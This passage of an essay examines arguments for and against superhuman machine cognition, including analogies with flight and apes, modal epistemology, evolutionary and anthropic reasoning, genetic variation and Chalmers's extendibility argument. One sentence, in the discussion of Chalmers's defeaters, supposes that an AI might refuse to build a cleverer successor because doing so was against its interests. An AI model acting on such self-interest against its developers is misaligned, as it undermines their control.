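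Efficiency is harder to judge. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines, and *flights of wonder*, the blog post that announced the results, concluded that "Evolution mostly won." One measure was mass multiplied by distance, divided by energy. On average estimates, one joule carries 2.2 kilograms of wandering albatross one metre, but only 0.61 kilograms of Boeing 747 and 0.042 kilograms of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. The gap is far larger if we ignore mass. A monarch butterfly can fly between 100 and 600 kilometres on one kilojoule, while a 747 moves about two millimetres.

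In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered plane, which scored 111.7 on the first measure, about fifty times the albatross's score. However, the scores exclude the energy the plane gets from the sun and the albatross gets from the wind, so the Zephyr's lead is weak evidence of how efficiently it turns energy into flight.

Fliers of similar size are more closely matched. Harvey and Inman (2021), in *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs*, reviewed measurements of how far birds and small drones can glide for each metre of height they lose. They expected a difference but found no definitive evidence that any gliding bird is more or less efficient than a comparable drone, partly because different methods of measuring birds give conflicting results. Domain-b's *Hummingbirds v/s helicopters* describes a test in which another team spun hummingbird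 wings like rotor blades and compared them with the blades of a microhelicopter. Average hummingbird wings did about as well as the blades, and the best were about 27 per cent more efficient. A living hummingbird would need only about half as much energy to hover if it could spin its wings instead of flapping them, but it has not evolved a way to do so.

The flight analogy supports the claim that machines could be better than people on some measures, perhaps by an enormous margin. It doesn't support the claim that they could be better on all measures, or even most. A defender can reply that airlines pay for speed and cargo, not for rolling like a swallow, and that engineers might beat birds at everything if somebody wanted them to. Perhaps they could, but this reply relies on a prediction about what engineers would do rather than on what they have already done.

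A machine that is better on only a few measures can still matter a great deal. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that aeroplanes had a major effect on war within two decades, but he also uses flight to explain his unease with predictions of human-level AI within a few decades. In his analogy, AI research from 1956 produced the equivalent of balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning supplied the engine. Kokotajlo and Brooks can agree on much of the analogy and still disagree about what comes next.

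### Bulldozers and skyscrapers

AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* gives bulldozers, aeroplanes and skyscrapers as examples, then extends the comparison to general problem-solving with only the word "similarly".

A bulldozer outdoes a person because its engine delivers more force than muscles can, and that explanation has no counterpart for thinking. The driver still decides where to push, so the bulldozer is better only at the part of the work that needs no thought. The examples and the conclusion share only the general description "a human ability that machines exceed", and a sceptic can say that thinking is not one of those abilities.

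A defender might reply that a physical organ also does our thinking, and that people have outdone every other organ they seriously tried to outdo. But then the argument depends on the premise that thinking is a physical process, and it could be made without the bulldozer comparison.

Machines such as bulldozers and cranes are counterexamples to the general principle, which some people find intuitive, that nobody could make a thing greater than its maker. A single crane that lifts more than its designers can is enough to refute it. If a sceptic restricts the principle to mental abilities, programs that play chess or Go better than the people who wrote them refute that version too. The sceptic can restrict it further, to general intelligence, but then it only restates the claim in dispute. For anyone who doesn't hold the principle, bulldozers and skyscrapers are only illustrations.

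### Chimpanzees and humans

The comparison with apes, unlike the one with flight, concerns minds. A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and consists of the same kinds of cells, but only humans have built cities and travelled to the moon. The argument is that if a fairly modest change in the brain made such a difference, another change of the same kind might make another. *Plenty of Room Above Us* makes a similar point on a longer scale, arguing that the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a village idiot is far greater than the difference between a village idiot and Einstein, vast as the second may seem.

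The comparison with apes shows that a brain need not differ radically from a chimpanzee's to support much greater abilities. It also shows that our failure to imagine a higher kind of thought is no evidence against it, since chimpanzees cannot conceive of algebra, yet algebra exists.

Comparing chimpanzees with humans doesn't show whether a further step exists. The two species give us only two points relating brains to ability, and these fit a curve that keeps rising, one that levels off a little above us, or one that jumps once and then stays flat. Adding the mouse doesn't help much, because there is no agreed scale for comparing the abilities of a mouse, a chimpanzee and Einstein.

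Language and culture are reasons to take the curve with a single jump seriously. People had brains of about the present size for well over a hundred thousand years before anybody farmed. Their power grew later because they could pass on what they learned, and each generation could build on earlier discoveries. Much of the difference between an engineer and a chimpanzee therefore comes from other people's work. A fairer test of the two brains would compare the chimpanzee with a human who had grown up without language, and that human would not build a rocket. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed as a fallacy the idea that intelligence and learning happen only in the brain.

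If the ability to accumulate knowledge is all-or-nothing, our ancestors may have already crossed the only threshold. A better brain might then learn faster or make fewer mistakes, but it would not surpass us in the way we surpass chimpanzees.

I don't think this settles the question in the sceptic's favour. After language, writing and printing also greatly improved how people share knowledge. People still share skills slowly, and a surgeon needs years to train another because she cannot hand over her skill directly. AISafety.info's page argues that AI systems could replicate themselves about as easily as people copy files, and could share information and skills much more easily than people can. Such copying would be a mechanism for a further step of roughly the same kind as language.

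The step would lead first to a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It does not directly support the idea of a single mind that grasps what no human could. The comparison with chimpanzees gives a reason to investigate that idea, but little evidence that it is true.

### The monkey and the moon

Sceptics have used analogies since the early decades of AI. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the first-step fallacy, a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples of supposed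 first steps include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3.

Dreyfus is right that success at the start of a task does not guarantee success at the end. His warning applies directly to the sixth step of the AI Impacts argument, which starts from what AI systems can do now.

Climbing fails as a route to the moon because trees have tops, and we know roughly how high they are. The two sides dispute whether present AI methods have a top below the human level, so the monkey analogy is circular. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a first step towards the 747, since both have fixed wings and engines that drive them forward, but no improvement to a hot air balloon would have produced an airliner. To judge whether an early success is a step towards a later one, we have to ask whether the mechanism behind the first could also produce the second.

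Dreyfus expected common sense to be the obstacle, so his prediction can be tested against evidence. If the same methods keep producing systems that cope with a wider range of everyday situations, the case for a barrier at common sense weakens, although there could be another barrier beyond it. Mitchell judged in 2021 that the abilities needed to play charades were far beyond any AI at the time. Language models have since become far more capable.

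Distant relatives of the monkey in this comparison did land on the moon, by building rockets instead of climbing taller trees. The first-step fallacy is therefore at most a reason to doubt a particular method or date, and it doesn't show that superhuman cognition is impossible.

### Perpetual motion and the speed of light

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that a machine with the general intelligence of a human, or even of a crow, is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is. They claim that engineers could build such a machine only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They hold that nobody can build such a model of a complex system like the brain. The second edition (2025) keeps the core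 argument.

We can reject a perpetual motion machine without examining its design, because the laws of thermodynamics apply to every design. Physicists have tested those laws independently and have never found an exception. The analogy with superhuman cognition would work only if there were an equally general law against building minds.

The analogy with perpetual motion machines fails in two important ways. First, nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, but human-level intelligence exists, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that complex systems such as the brain obey the laws of physics. The barrier they describe is therefore a limit on engineering rather than on what physics allows. Second, it blocks only one route, emulating the brain. Flight shows that engineers can succeed by another route without fully understanding the natural one. Kokotajlo quotes a history of flapping-wing aircraft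 according to which a comprehensive aerodynamic theory of flapping "remains an outstanding problem", yet aeroplanes have flown for more than a century without one.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the reply that new mathematics might remove the barrier. They answer that this would take discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance is possible. They also say they have considered and rejected the alternatives to emulation. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport objects that they claim a mathematical impossibility without a mathematical proof, and rule out only the kinds of model known today. He adds that a machine might need only to produce behaviour as good as ours, by any method. Human drivers, for instance, are far from perfect,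 so a self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical guarantee of safety to match them.

The case against machine intelligence thus depends on whether Landgrebe and Smith are right about complex systems and emulation. The comparison with perpetual motion illustrates how strong a claim they are making, but it doesn't make that claim more probable.

Faster-than-light travel is a better analogy for a ceiling, because people have repeatedly found ways to travel faster, yet speed has a limit. According to relativity, the energy needed to accelerate an object grows without bound as it approaches the speed of light. Someone extrapolating from horses to trains to rockets would not have guessed this. Cognition may well have a limit too, and a long run of improvements would not rule one out.

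But a limit on cognition could lie far above the human level. Light travels about 30 million times as fast as a sprinter, which leaves plenty of room for superhuman speed. For this comparison to support a ceiling near the human level, a sceptic would have to show that human thought is already close to the physical limit on cognition.

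## What do existing minds prove about possible ones?

Whatever exists is possible. Most philosophers accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*, and it is the safest step in the case for superhuman cognition. Human brains exist, so if thinking is something brains do, the laws of nature allow a physical thing to prove theorems and understand jokes. A sceptic who rejects this conclusion has to hold that something nonphysical does a substantial part of the thinking. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for one this strong.

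However, an existence proof covers only the case that exists, which here is a living brain that grew from an embryo and spent twenty years learning from other people. It doesn't follow that a computer could do the same, and no human can be an example of performance that exceeds every human's.

Even the human level is harder to define than it looks, because no single person can match every specialist. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole population as its existence proof. A single system that equalled the best specialist in every field would not surpass any of them in their own field, but it would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived. The human population thus comes close to proving that one kind of superhuman cognition is possible, but it doesn't show that one mind could hold abilities now spread across billions of people. Bostrom refused to count the scientific community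 as a superintelligence for a similar reason.

### From actual cases to possible ones

Most things we believe possible have never happened. Nobody has broken the table in your office, but you know it could break. In *Similarity and Possibility*, Roca-Royes (2017) explains this kind of knowledge as extrapolation from what has happened to similar things. For instance, we know that we could survive a six-hour cardiac arrest because somebody has.

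Roca-Royes (2023) sets out the steps in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*. Here, *a* is your wooden table and *b* is another wooden table, which broke last year.

1. *b* was a wooden table, and later it broke.
2. What happens is possible, so it was possible for *b* to break.
3. Nature is uniform, so things that are alike in the relevant respects can do and suffer similar things. Any wooden table can therefore break.
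4. *a* is a wooden table, so *a* can break.

She calls *b* an epistemic counterpart of *a*, and the shared property that justifies the inference (being a wooden table) an epistemic anchor. Without an anchor the inference fails, even if it has the same form. For example, your neighbour grew from a particular sperm and egg. The activist Malala Yousafzai is also human, but we cannot conclude that she could have grown from those same cells, because being human is no evidence of which particular cells a person could have come from.

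Applying the method to minds requires a property that brains share with computers and that explains why brains can think. Being made of matter doesn't explain why, because bricks are made of matter too, and neither does processing information, because pocket calculators also do that. Having the kind of organisation on which human thought depends would explain it, but nobody knows what that organisation is.

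The method leaves a further gap for superhuman cognition because it starts from something that has already happened. Programs have outplayed every human at Go, so we can reasonably infer that similar programs could do so at similar games. But we know of no mind that outthinks every human across most tasks, so we have no comparable case to reason from. Roca-Royes attributes such gaps partly to the limits of present evidence and thinks that inquirers can narrow some of them. A good theory of what intelligence depends on could provide the missing basis for the inference before anyone built such a machine.

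The philosopher Peter van Inwagen is more pessimistic. In a 1998 paper, which the blog post *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) summarises, he accepts that we know a lot about everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left, but denies that we know much about remote ones. He compares philosophers who are confident about remote possibilities to people in prescientific times, who judged nearby distances well by eye and so trusted their eyes about the distance to the stars.

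His best-known example is transparent iron. We can imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for creating it and holding up something like a sheet of glass to a cheering audience. But the scene fits equally well with a hoax, or with scientists staging a parody of the ceremony. To imagine transparent iron itself, we would have to fill in enough detail to rule out such alternatives, and we can't. Stories about superhuman machines have the same weakness, because we can picture a computer winning every prize in mathematics without picturing the thoughts that won them.

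Van Inwagen also warns against treating the absence of a contradiction as proof of possibility. If a map marked some islands "uninhabitable" but didn't claim to mark them all, it would be foolish to conclude that people could live on every unmarked island.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, object that van Inwagen's argument assumes the philosopher Stephen Yablo's account of possibility, which has its own problems. But the point about the map and the rough distinction between near and remote possibilities don't depend on that account. A mathematician as good as the best alive who never needed sleep would be a small departure from what we know, while Chalmers's AI++, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, would be an enormous one. Van Inwagen does allow conclusions deduced from facts about how the world is put together, so science could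 settle whether such minds are possible even if imagining them can't.

### The argument from evolution

People who argue that superhuman cognition is feasible often appeal to how human minds came about as well as to the fact that they exist. They reason that if natural selection could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and probably faster.

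Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, turn this thought into an argument with four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce human intelligence.
3. If evolution can manage this without extraordinary luck, engineers should not find it extremely hard to build a machine that is as intelligent as a human.
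4. If engineers do not find it extremely hard, they will probably succeed before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. They point out that the third needs some optimism about engineers, and that the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. With enough optimism we wouldn't need the argument, because we would expect engineers to solve even problems that defeat evolution.

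Engineers could avoid relying on ingenuity by copying evolution's method and breeding programs on fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing this would take if it had to match the work of every nervous system in our evolutionary past. They assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time, roughly a tenth of them in insects, over a period of a billion years. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations to simulate one second of activity. To simulate the billion years in one year, a computer would need 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ with simpler neuron models to 10⁴⁴ with more detailed ones. The most powerful supercomputer when they wrote could perform 10¹⁶.

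Engineers could skip much of evolution's work. They don't need to evolve immune systems or keep producing mutations that have always been lethal, and they can select directly for intelligence, which nature rarely does. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They doubt the reduction is large enough for this version of the argument to succeed, which leaves the four-premise argument and its second premise.

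### The luck we could not have noticed

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth, the only planet we have examined closely, doesn't rule out that it is very hard to evolve, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, in which the process that puts observers in a position to collect evidence also determines some of that evidence.

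How much we can infer from our own existence depends on which of two principles we use. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers in her reference class, for example all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, because she exists, she should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things being equal.

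Suppose the universe contains 1,000 planets with life, and we begin by giving equal probability to two hypotheses. Intelligence evolves on all 1,000 under "Easy" and on exactly one under "Hard". Each planet where it evolves has the same number of observers.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Planets with intelligent observers | 1,000 | 1 |
| Share of observers who find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
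| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Under SSA, a randomly chosen observer is certain to find intelligence in her planet's past on either hypothesis, so finding it teaches her nothing. Under SIA, she multiplies each probability by the number of observers in her position, which favours Easy by 1,000 to 1. (The example assumes that somebody evolves on either hypothesis. If Hard made it likely that the whole universe would stay empty, the existence of any observers would count against it under SSA too.)

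With the original figure of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, SIA favors Easy so strongly that almost no other evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence made Hard a trillion trillion times more probable than Easy, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Many people will find this suspicious, since it settles a question of biology with almost no biological evidence. More strangely still, SIA requires anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that we live in one.

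Under SSA, we have to rely more on evidence, and it must be evidence that the selection effect doesn't influence. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation, which none of our ancestors needed. Suppose we consider it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us and that it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth then makes the second hypothesis 100 times as probable as the first.

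The same reasoning applies to clever animals outside our own ancestry. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, evolved similar abilities. One called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Observers must find that intelligence evolved at least once on their planet, but not that much of it evolved several times, so this convergent evolution is evidence that the early stages are not extremely hard.

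Shulman's slides list the remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the step from an octopus, a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one. The wormlike ancestor may also, by extraordinary luck, have already had a type of nervous system that later evolution could easily extend. Eyes show how this could happen, since they evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy but all use proteins and some regulatory genes that the animals' common ancestor already had. The octopus may also think in a way that works well for an octopus but can't be extended to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program's methods can't.

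The absence of other animals at our cognitive level does not show that the last step to it was hard. Humans have wiped out every other hominid and occupy the niche such an animal would need. If the first species to reach our level usually prevents a second, it will be alone even when the step is easy.

The timing of evolution gives some evidence about that last step. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to pick five locks of very different difficulty, where we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, the hard locks all take about the same time, because anyone who spent longer on them ran out of time. Even a lock that would take a million years on average takes around 15 minutes in these attempts. We therefore can't tell how hard a step in evolution was from how long it took, but we can learn something about the number of hard steps from how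 much time was left at the end.

If there are *n* hard steps and a planet stays habitable for a time *T*, the chance that a successful planet finishes by time *t* is roughly (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. Shulman and Bostrom use estimates that the Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, so *t*/*T* is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as ours, compared with about one in 70,000 with 50 steps. The Earth's timing is therefore consistent with a handful of hard steps but not with hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

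Even one hard step is a problem for the argument, since the model doesn't limit how hard a single step could be. They conclude that SIA strongly supports the second premise and that SSA perhaps supports it moderately, although if intelligence evolved very easily, it would also be surprising that we appeared so late in the planet's life. In his reply to critics, Chalmers says he is fairly sympathetic to SIA, but he still makes the evolutionary argument secondary and relies mainly on brain emulation: the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and the simulation would be as intelligent as the original.

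Neither argument extends beyond human-level intelligence. As far as we know, evolution has produced nothing more intelligent than humans, so its record cannot show that greater intelligence is easy to produce, or even possible.

### Exceptional people and their genes

Albert Einstein and John von Neumann had brains of ordinary human size, made of ordinary cells, which proves that such a brain can do far more than most brains do. But superhuman cognition by definition exceeds that of the most capable humans, so even the greatest genius shows only the highest level reached so far. The best human minds may already be near a limit, as sprinters may be. Sprinters still break records, but only by hundredths of a second, as we would expect if they were close to a limit.

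The physicist Stephen Hsu starts from evidence that thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a small amount. Everybody has a mix of favourable and unfavourable ones. Hsu argues that a person with the favourable version of nearly all of them would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

A simplified model shows why the gap could be so large. Suppose 10,000 variants each add one point, and a person has an even chance of getting each one. The average person has 5,000 points, and the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × ½ × ½, which is 50. Among eight billion people, the luckiest would have roughly 5,300 points, a little over six standard deviations above average. The maximum of 10,000 points is 100 standard deviations above average, and reaching it is as unlikely as tossing 10,000 heads in a row.

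The model assumes that the effects of the variants add up however many a person has, but they may not. Two variants that each help an otherwise average brain might do nothing together, or do harm, and researchers have measured their effects only in people within the normal range. It is also unclear what 100 standard deviations of intelligence would mean. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, and there is no agreed way to tell which problems someone with a score that extreme could solve.

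These doubts grow with distance from the people observed so far, so they weaken a modest conclusion much less. Someone eight standard deviations above average would be impossible only if the effects stopped adding up just past the best score that chance has produced so far. Hsu's argument therefore makes it plausible that a human brain could be somewhat better than any that has existed. It gives much weaker support to anything like AI++, and none to the claim that engineers could build a better mind out of other materials.

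### Is the human range narrow?

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects another argument from human variation, though calling it superficially plausible. The argument is that the slowest and the cleverest people have almost identical brains, so the human range must be a thin band in the space of possible minds. An AI that reached the bottom of that band would then pass the top almost at once.

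Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asks us to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some do hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon. It already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. Somebody who is building a first car from scratch, and has not yet matched the slowest rocket car, would be wrong to expect to catch the fastest soon after reaching two miles per hour. The homemade car lacks that design work, and getting it up to rocket speed could take two centuries.

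The cleverest people may have better-built copies of the same brain design as everyone else. Harmful mutations keep appearing as natural selection removes them. If these mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, ability would vary widely however hard the design was to improve, so the range would be weak evidence of that difficulty. Grace adds that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, but AI was not about to overtake living humans when it passed the level of dead ones years ago.

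A commenter under the post suggested that a similar argument at least shows that greatly superhuman intelligence is physically possible. Grace agreed that AI far beyond human abilities is likely, but did not see how this argument supported it. But the explanation from mutations fits well with the modest version of Hsu's argument. If even the cleverest people carry some harmful mutations, a person with none would be cleverer than all of them, just as a car with no faults would be faster than a yard full of faulty cars of the same model. This does not show whether a better model exists.

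### Can the method be extended?

Chalmers's argument for AI above the human level doesn't depend on human variation. He calls a method of producing AI extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. He argues that if there is human-level AI, people will first produce it by an extendible method, that they will soon be able to extend that method, and that extending it will yield AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

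By Chalmers's own account, the last two steps follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Biological reproduction plainly isn't extendible. It creates human-level intelligence every day, but getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. This is awkward for Chalmers, who relies mainly on emulation to show that human-level AI is coming. He answers that emulations would help people find an extendible method, since researchers could run them faster, modify them and learn from them how thinking works.

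He expects better results from programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, because people have usually been able to improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after getting it to work. But a system that learns only by imitating people has the same weakness as an emulation, since perfect imitation would only bring it level with the people it copied. This particular limit does not apply to systems that learn from whether their answers are right.

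The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small, finite extension is enough for his argument. Whether a small extension is enough depends on where it starts. Chalmers defines human-level AI as AI at least as intelligent as an *average* human, so the method may have to improve a system from average intelligence to beyond that of the smartest human who ever lived. If Grace is right, the similarity of human brains doesn't guarantee that this gap is small for a machine.

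A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a useful parody of the idea. It defines a superteacher as a teacher whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that simply extending ordinary training may not produce a superteacher, and that the capacity of pupils' brains may cause diminishing returns. A defender of machine intelligence has to show that software differs from teaching in these respects. It differs in at least one, because engineers can enlarge a computer but teachers cannot enlarge a pupil's brain. However, a larger computer helps only if the method makes good use of it.

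Chalmers allows for two kinds of defeater. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are cases in which those who could build a better system don't want to, or others stop them. He thinks the motivational kind is the most likely, and it could apply to machines as well as people, since an AI might decide that creating a cleverer successor was against its interests. A defeater can be hard to distinguish from a missing capacity, because a permanent shortage of some resource might mean that people never had the capacity in the first place.

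Chalmers gives three options to an opponent who denies the capacity itself. Humans may already be as intelligent as any system can be. They may be at a local peak, with better minds elsewhere but no easy path to them. Or better minds may be possible, but people may only be clever enough to create minds up to their own level. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible in advance, because each would put a boundary exactly where humans happen to be.

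## Would it be a coincidence if humans stood at the upper limit?

Chalmers gives a short form of the coincidence argument when he complains that a boundary would have to lie exactly where humans happen to be. The ceiling, meaning the highest attainable level of cognition, could in principle lie anywhere from the human level upwards, so it would be odd if it lay just at the human level. Unlike comparisons with aeroplanes or octopuses, this argument seems to rely on almost no facts about how minds work, but it does rely on an assumption about how likely the ceiling is to lie at each level.

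### How its defenders put it

Yudkowsky gave a version of the argument in a comment on his August 2007 blog post. The post, as *[SEQ RERUN] Science as Attire* summarises it, criticised people who treat science as a set of technical-sounding terms rather than detailed models of the world. A reader suggested that the human level might be an approximate upper bound, that progress beyond it might bring very poor returns, or that a ceiling might lie above us but well short of anything incomprehensible. Yudkowsky conceded that without a specific model of cognition, nobody could disprove "a magical upper bound" exactly above human intelligence. But he thought the principle of mediocrity, which holds that humans have no special place in the universe, weighed heavily against assuming one. He added that evolution doesn't build optimal systems and that human reasoning has many known flaws.

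The principle of mediocrity is weak support by itself. The physicist David Deutsch rejects it in *The Beginning of Infinity*. In a passage that *Less Wrong 02* quotes, he observes that giving up human-centred theories proved so fruitful that people turned the habit into a universal principle. But astronomers had to study the planets to learn that the Earth is not at the centre, and their discovery doesn't tell us where humans stand on any other scale. If we applied the principle to the blue whale's weight, we would wrongly expect many animals to be heavier.

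Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more specific reason to think we are far from the top. He calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth). He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we are optimally adapted to it. Evolution changes a brain over hundreds of thousands of years, while a civilisation can develop in a few thousand. A species that slowly becomes cleverer will therefore start a civilisation soon after it becomes able to, before evolution has made it much cleverer.

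If Bostrom is right, the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation explains why humans are about as intelligent as they are, without any need for a ceiling. It would then be a coincidence if that minimum were also the maximum for any mind. However, the two could still be close together. Perhaps starting a civilisation takes nearly the best mind that neurons can form, which would help to explain why only one species has done it.

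The coincidence argument concerns the best system that anyone could build, and engineers might stop well short of that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself, which apply even to an optimal reasoner, from earlier limits, where shortcomings in the initial AI could stall further improvement. It also points out that if a galaxy-sized mind would be more intelligent than a star-sized one, nobody will reach the higher level for a very long time. It would not be a coincidence if an AI that learns only by imitating people stalled close to the human level.

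### The argument in numbers

Suppose we can measure cognitive performance on a scale where the best human scores 1. The upper limit on performance must be at least 1, since the best human has reached it. Suppose also that the limit is at most 1,000,000, and that we think it equally likely to lie in each of the six factors of ten in that range. The chance that it lies within a factor of two of the best human is then log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5%.

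Under the same model, the probability is 99.9% that the ceiling is at least 1% above the human level, 83% that it is at least ten times as high as the human level, and 50% that it is at least a thousand times as high. The argument is therefore strongest against a ceiling exactly at the human level, which few sceptics defend. It is much weaker against the view that machines could be a few times better than us, but not vastly better.

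The figure of a million is also a guess. The chance that the ceiling lies within a factor of two of the human level rises to 10% if the ceiling could be at most a thousand times that level, and to 30% if it could be at most ten times. Nobody can choose among these ranges without already knowing something about the limits of cognition.

### The principle of indifference

The model relies on the principle of indifference, Keynes's name for the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when we know of no reason to favour any of them. The rule works well for dice, because everybody agrees on what the six possibilities are, but it can give conflicting answers for continuous quantities. In a standard example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to two centimetres. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides of one centimetre or less. Such a cube has a volume of at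 most one cubic centimetre out of a possible eight, so if every volume is equally likely, only an eighth of the cubes are that small. The principle supports both answers, because we have no reason to favour length over volume.

The same thing happens with minds. Suppose that the best human needs an hour for some task and that the best possible system could be anything up to a million times as fast.

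| What we treat as equally likely | Chance that the ceiling is within a factor of two of the best human |
|---|---|
| Every factor of ten in speed | 5% |
| Every speed | about one in a million |
| Every time taken | 50% |

If we treat every speed as equally likely, nearly all the possibilities lie in the hundreds of thousands and hardly any lie between 1 and 2, so a ceiling near the human level is extremely unlikely. If we treat every time as equally likely, half the possibilities lie between thirty minutes and an hour, so the probability of such a ceiling is one half. The results differ even though speed and time describe exactly the same performances.

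The logarithmic version in the first row has the advantage of giving 5% whether we measure speed or time, because multiplying the speed by ten divides the time by ten. It is a sensible default for a quantity whose order of magnitude we don't know. But it still needs an upper limit to its range, and it still derives a specific probability from our lack of knowledge.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh draws no such conclusion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to a limit, but equally little reason to suppose that the limit must be far beyond us. Those two statements alone give no grounds for choosing a particular probability, whether 5% or 50%. Joseph Carlsmith, by contrast, claims in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He bases this on physical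 constraints on the brain, the variation in ability among people and across species, and the artificial systems that already match or exceed people at tasks such as calculation and playing games, rather than on spreading probability evenly. These are all evidence, though each needs its own defence, and the argument from human variation is weak if Grace is right.

A precise definition of intelligence doesn't tell us how close humans are to the upper limit. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter uses a measure that scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across a vast range of possible environments. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. One could stretch the scale to put the top infinitely far away, but Hutter finds the original more plausible, because on it an agent that scores 1 is a thousand times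 as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more intelligent. He can't say where humans fall on this scale. We may score so low that a better machine would look to us like an explosion of intelligence. We may also be close to the top already, in which case machines with enormous computing power, but inputs and outputs as limited as ours, would be more intelligent than us without being incomprehensible.

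### Kelly's objection that there is no single scale

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so it is a mistake to look for the right scale, and "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He finds no scientific evidence for a single intelligence ranking of animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways.

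In the same essay, Kelly asks why we think the limit of intelligence is far above us, and why we couldn't already be at the maximum. To ask this, he has to set aside his own point about dimensions, because a maximum requires a single scale and he argues that intelligence doesn't have one.

We can compare people and machines one task at a time instead of on a single scale of intelligence. A system that is at least as good as every human at every task, and better at some, is better overall, however many dimensions intelligence has. A system that clearly beats the best humans at most tasks but loses at a few still meets the broad definition of superhuman cognition. Which tasks count depends on what we care about rather than on the nature of intelligence.

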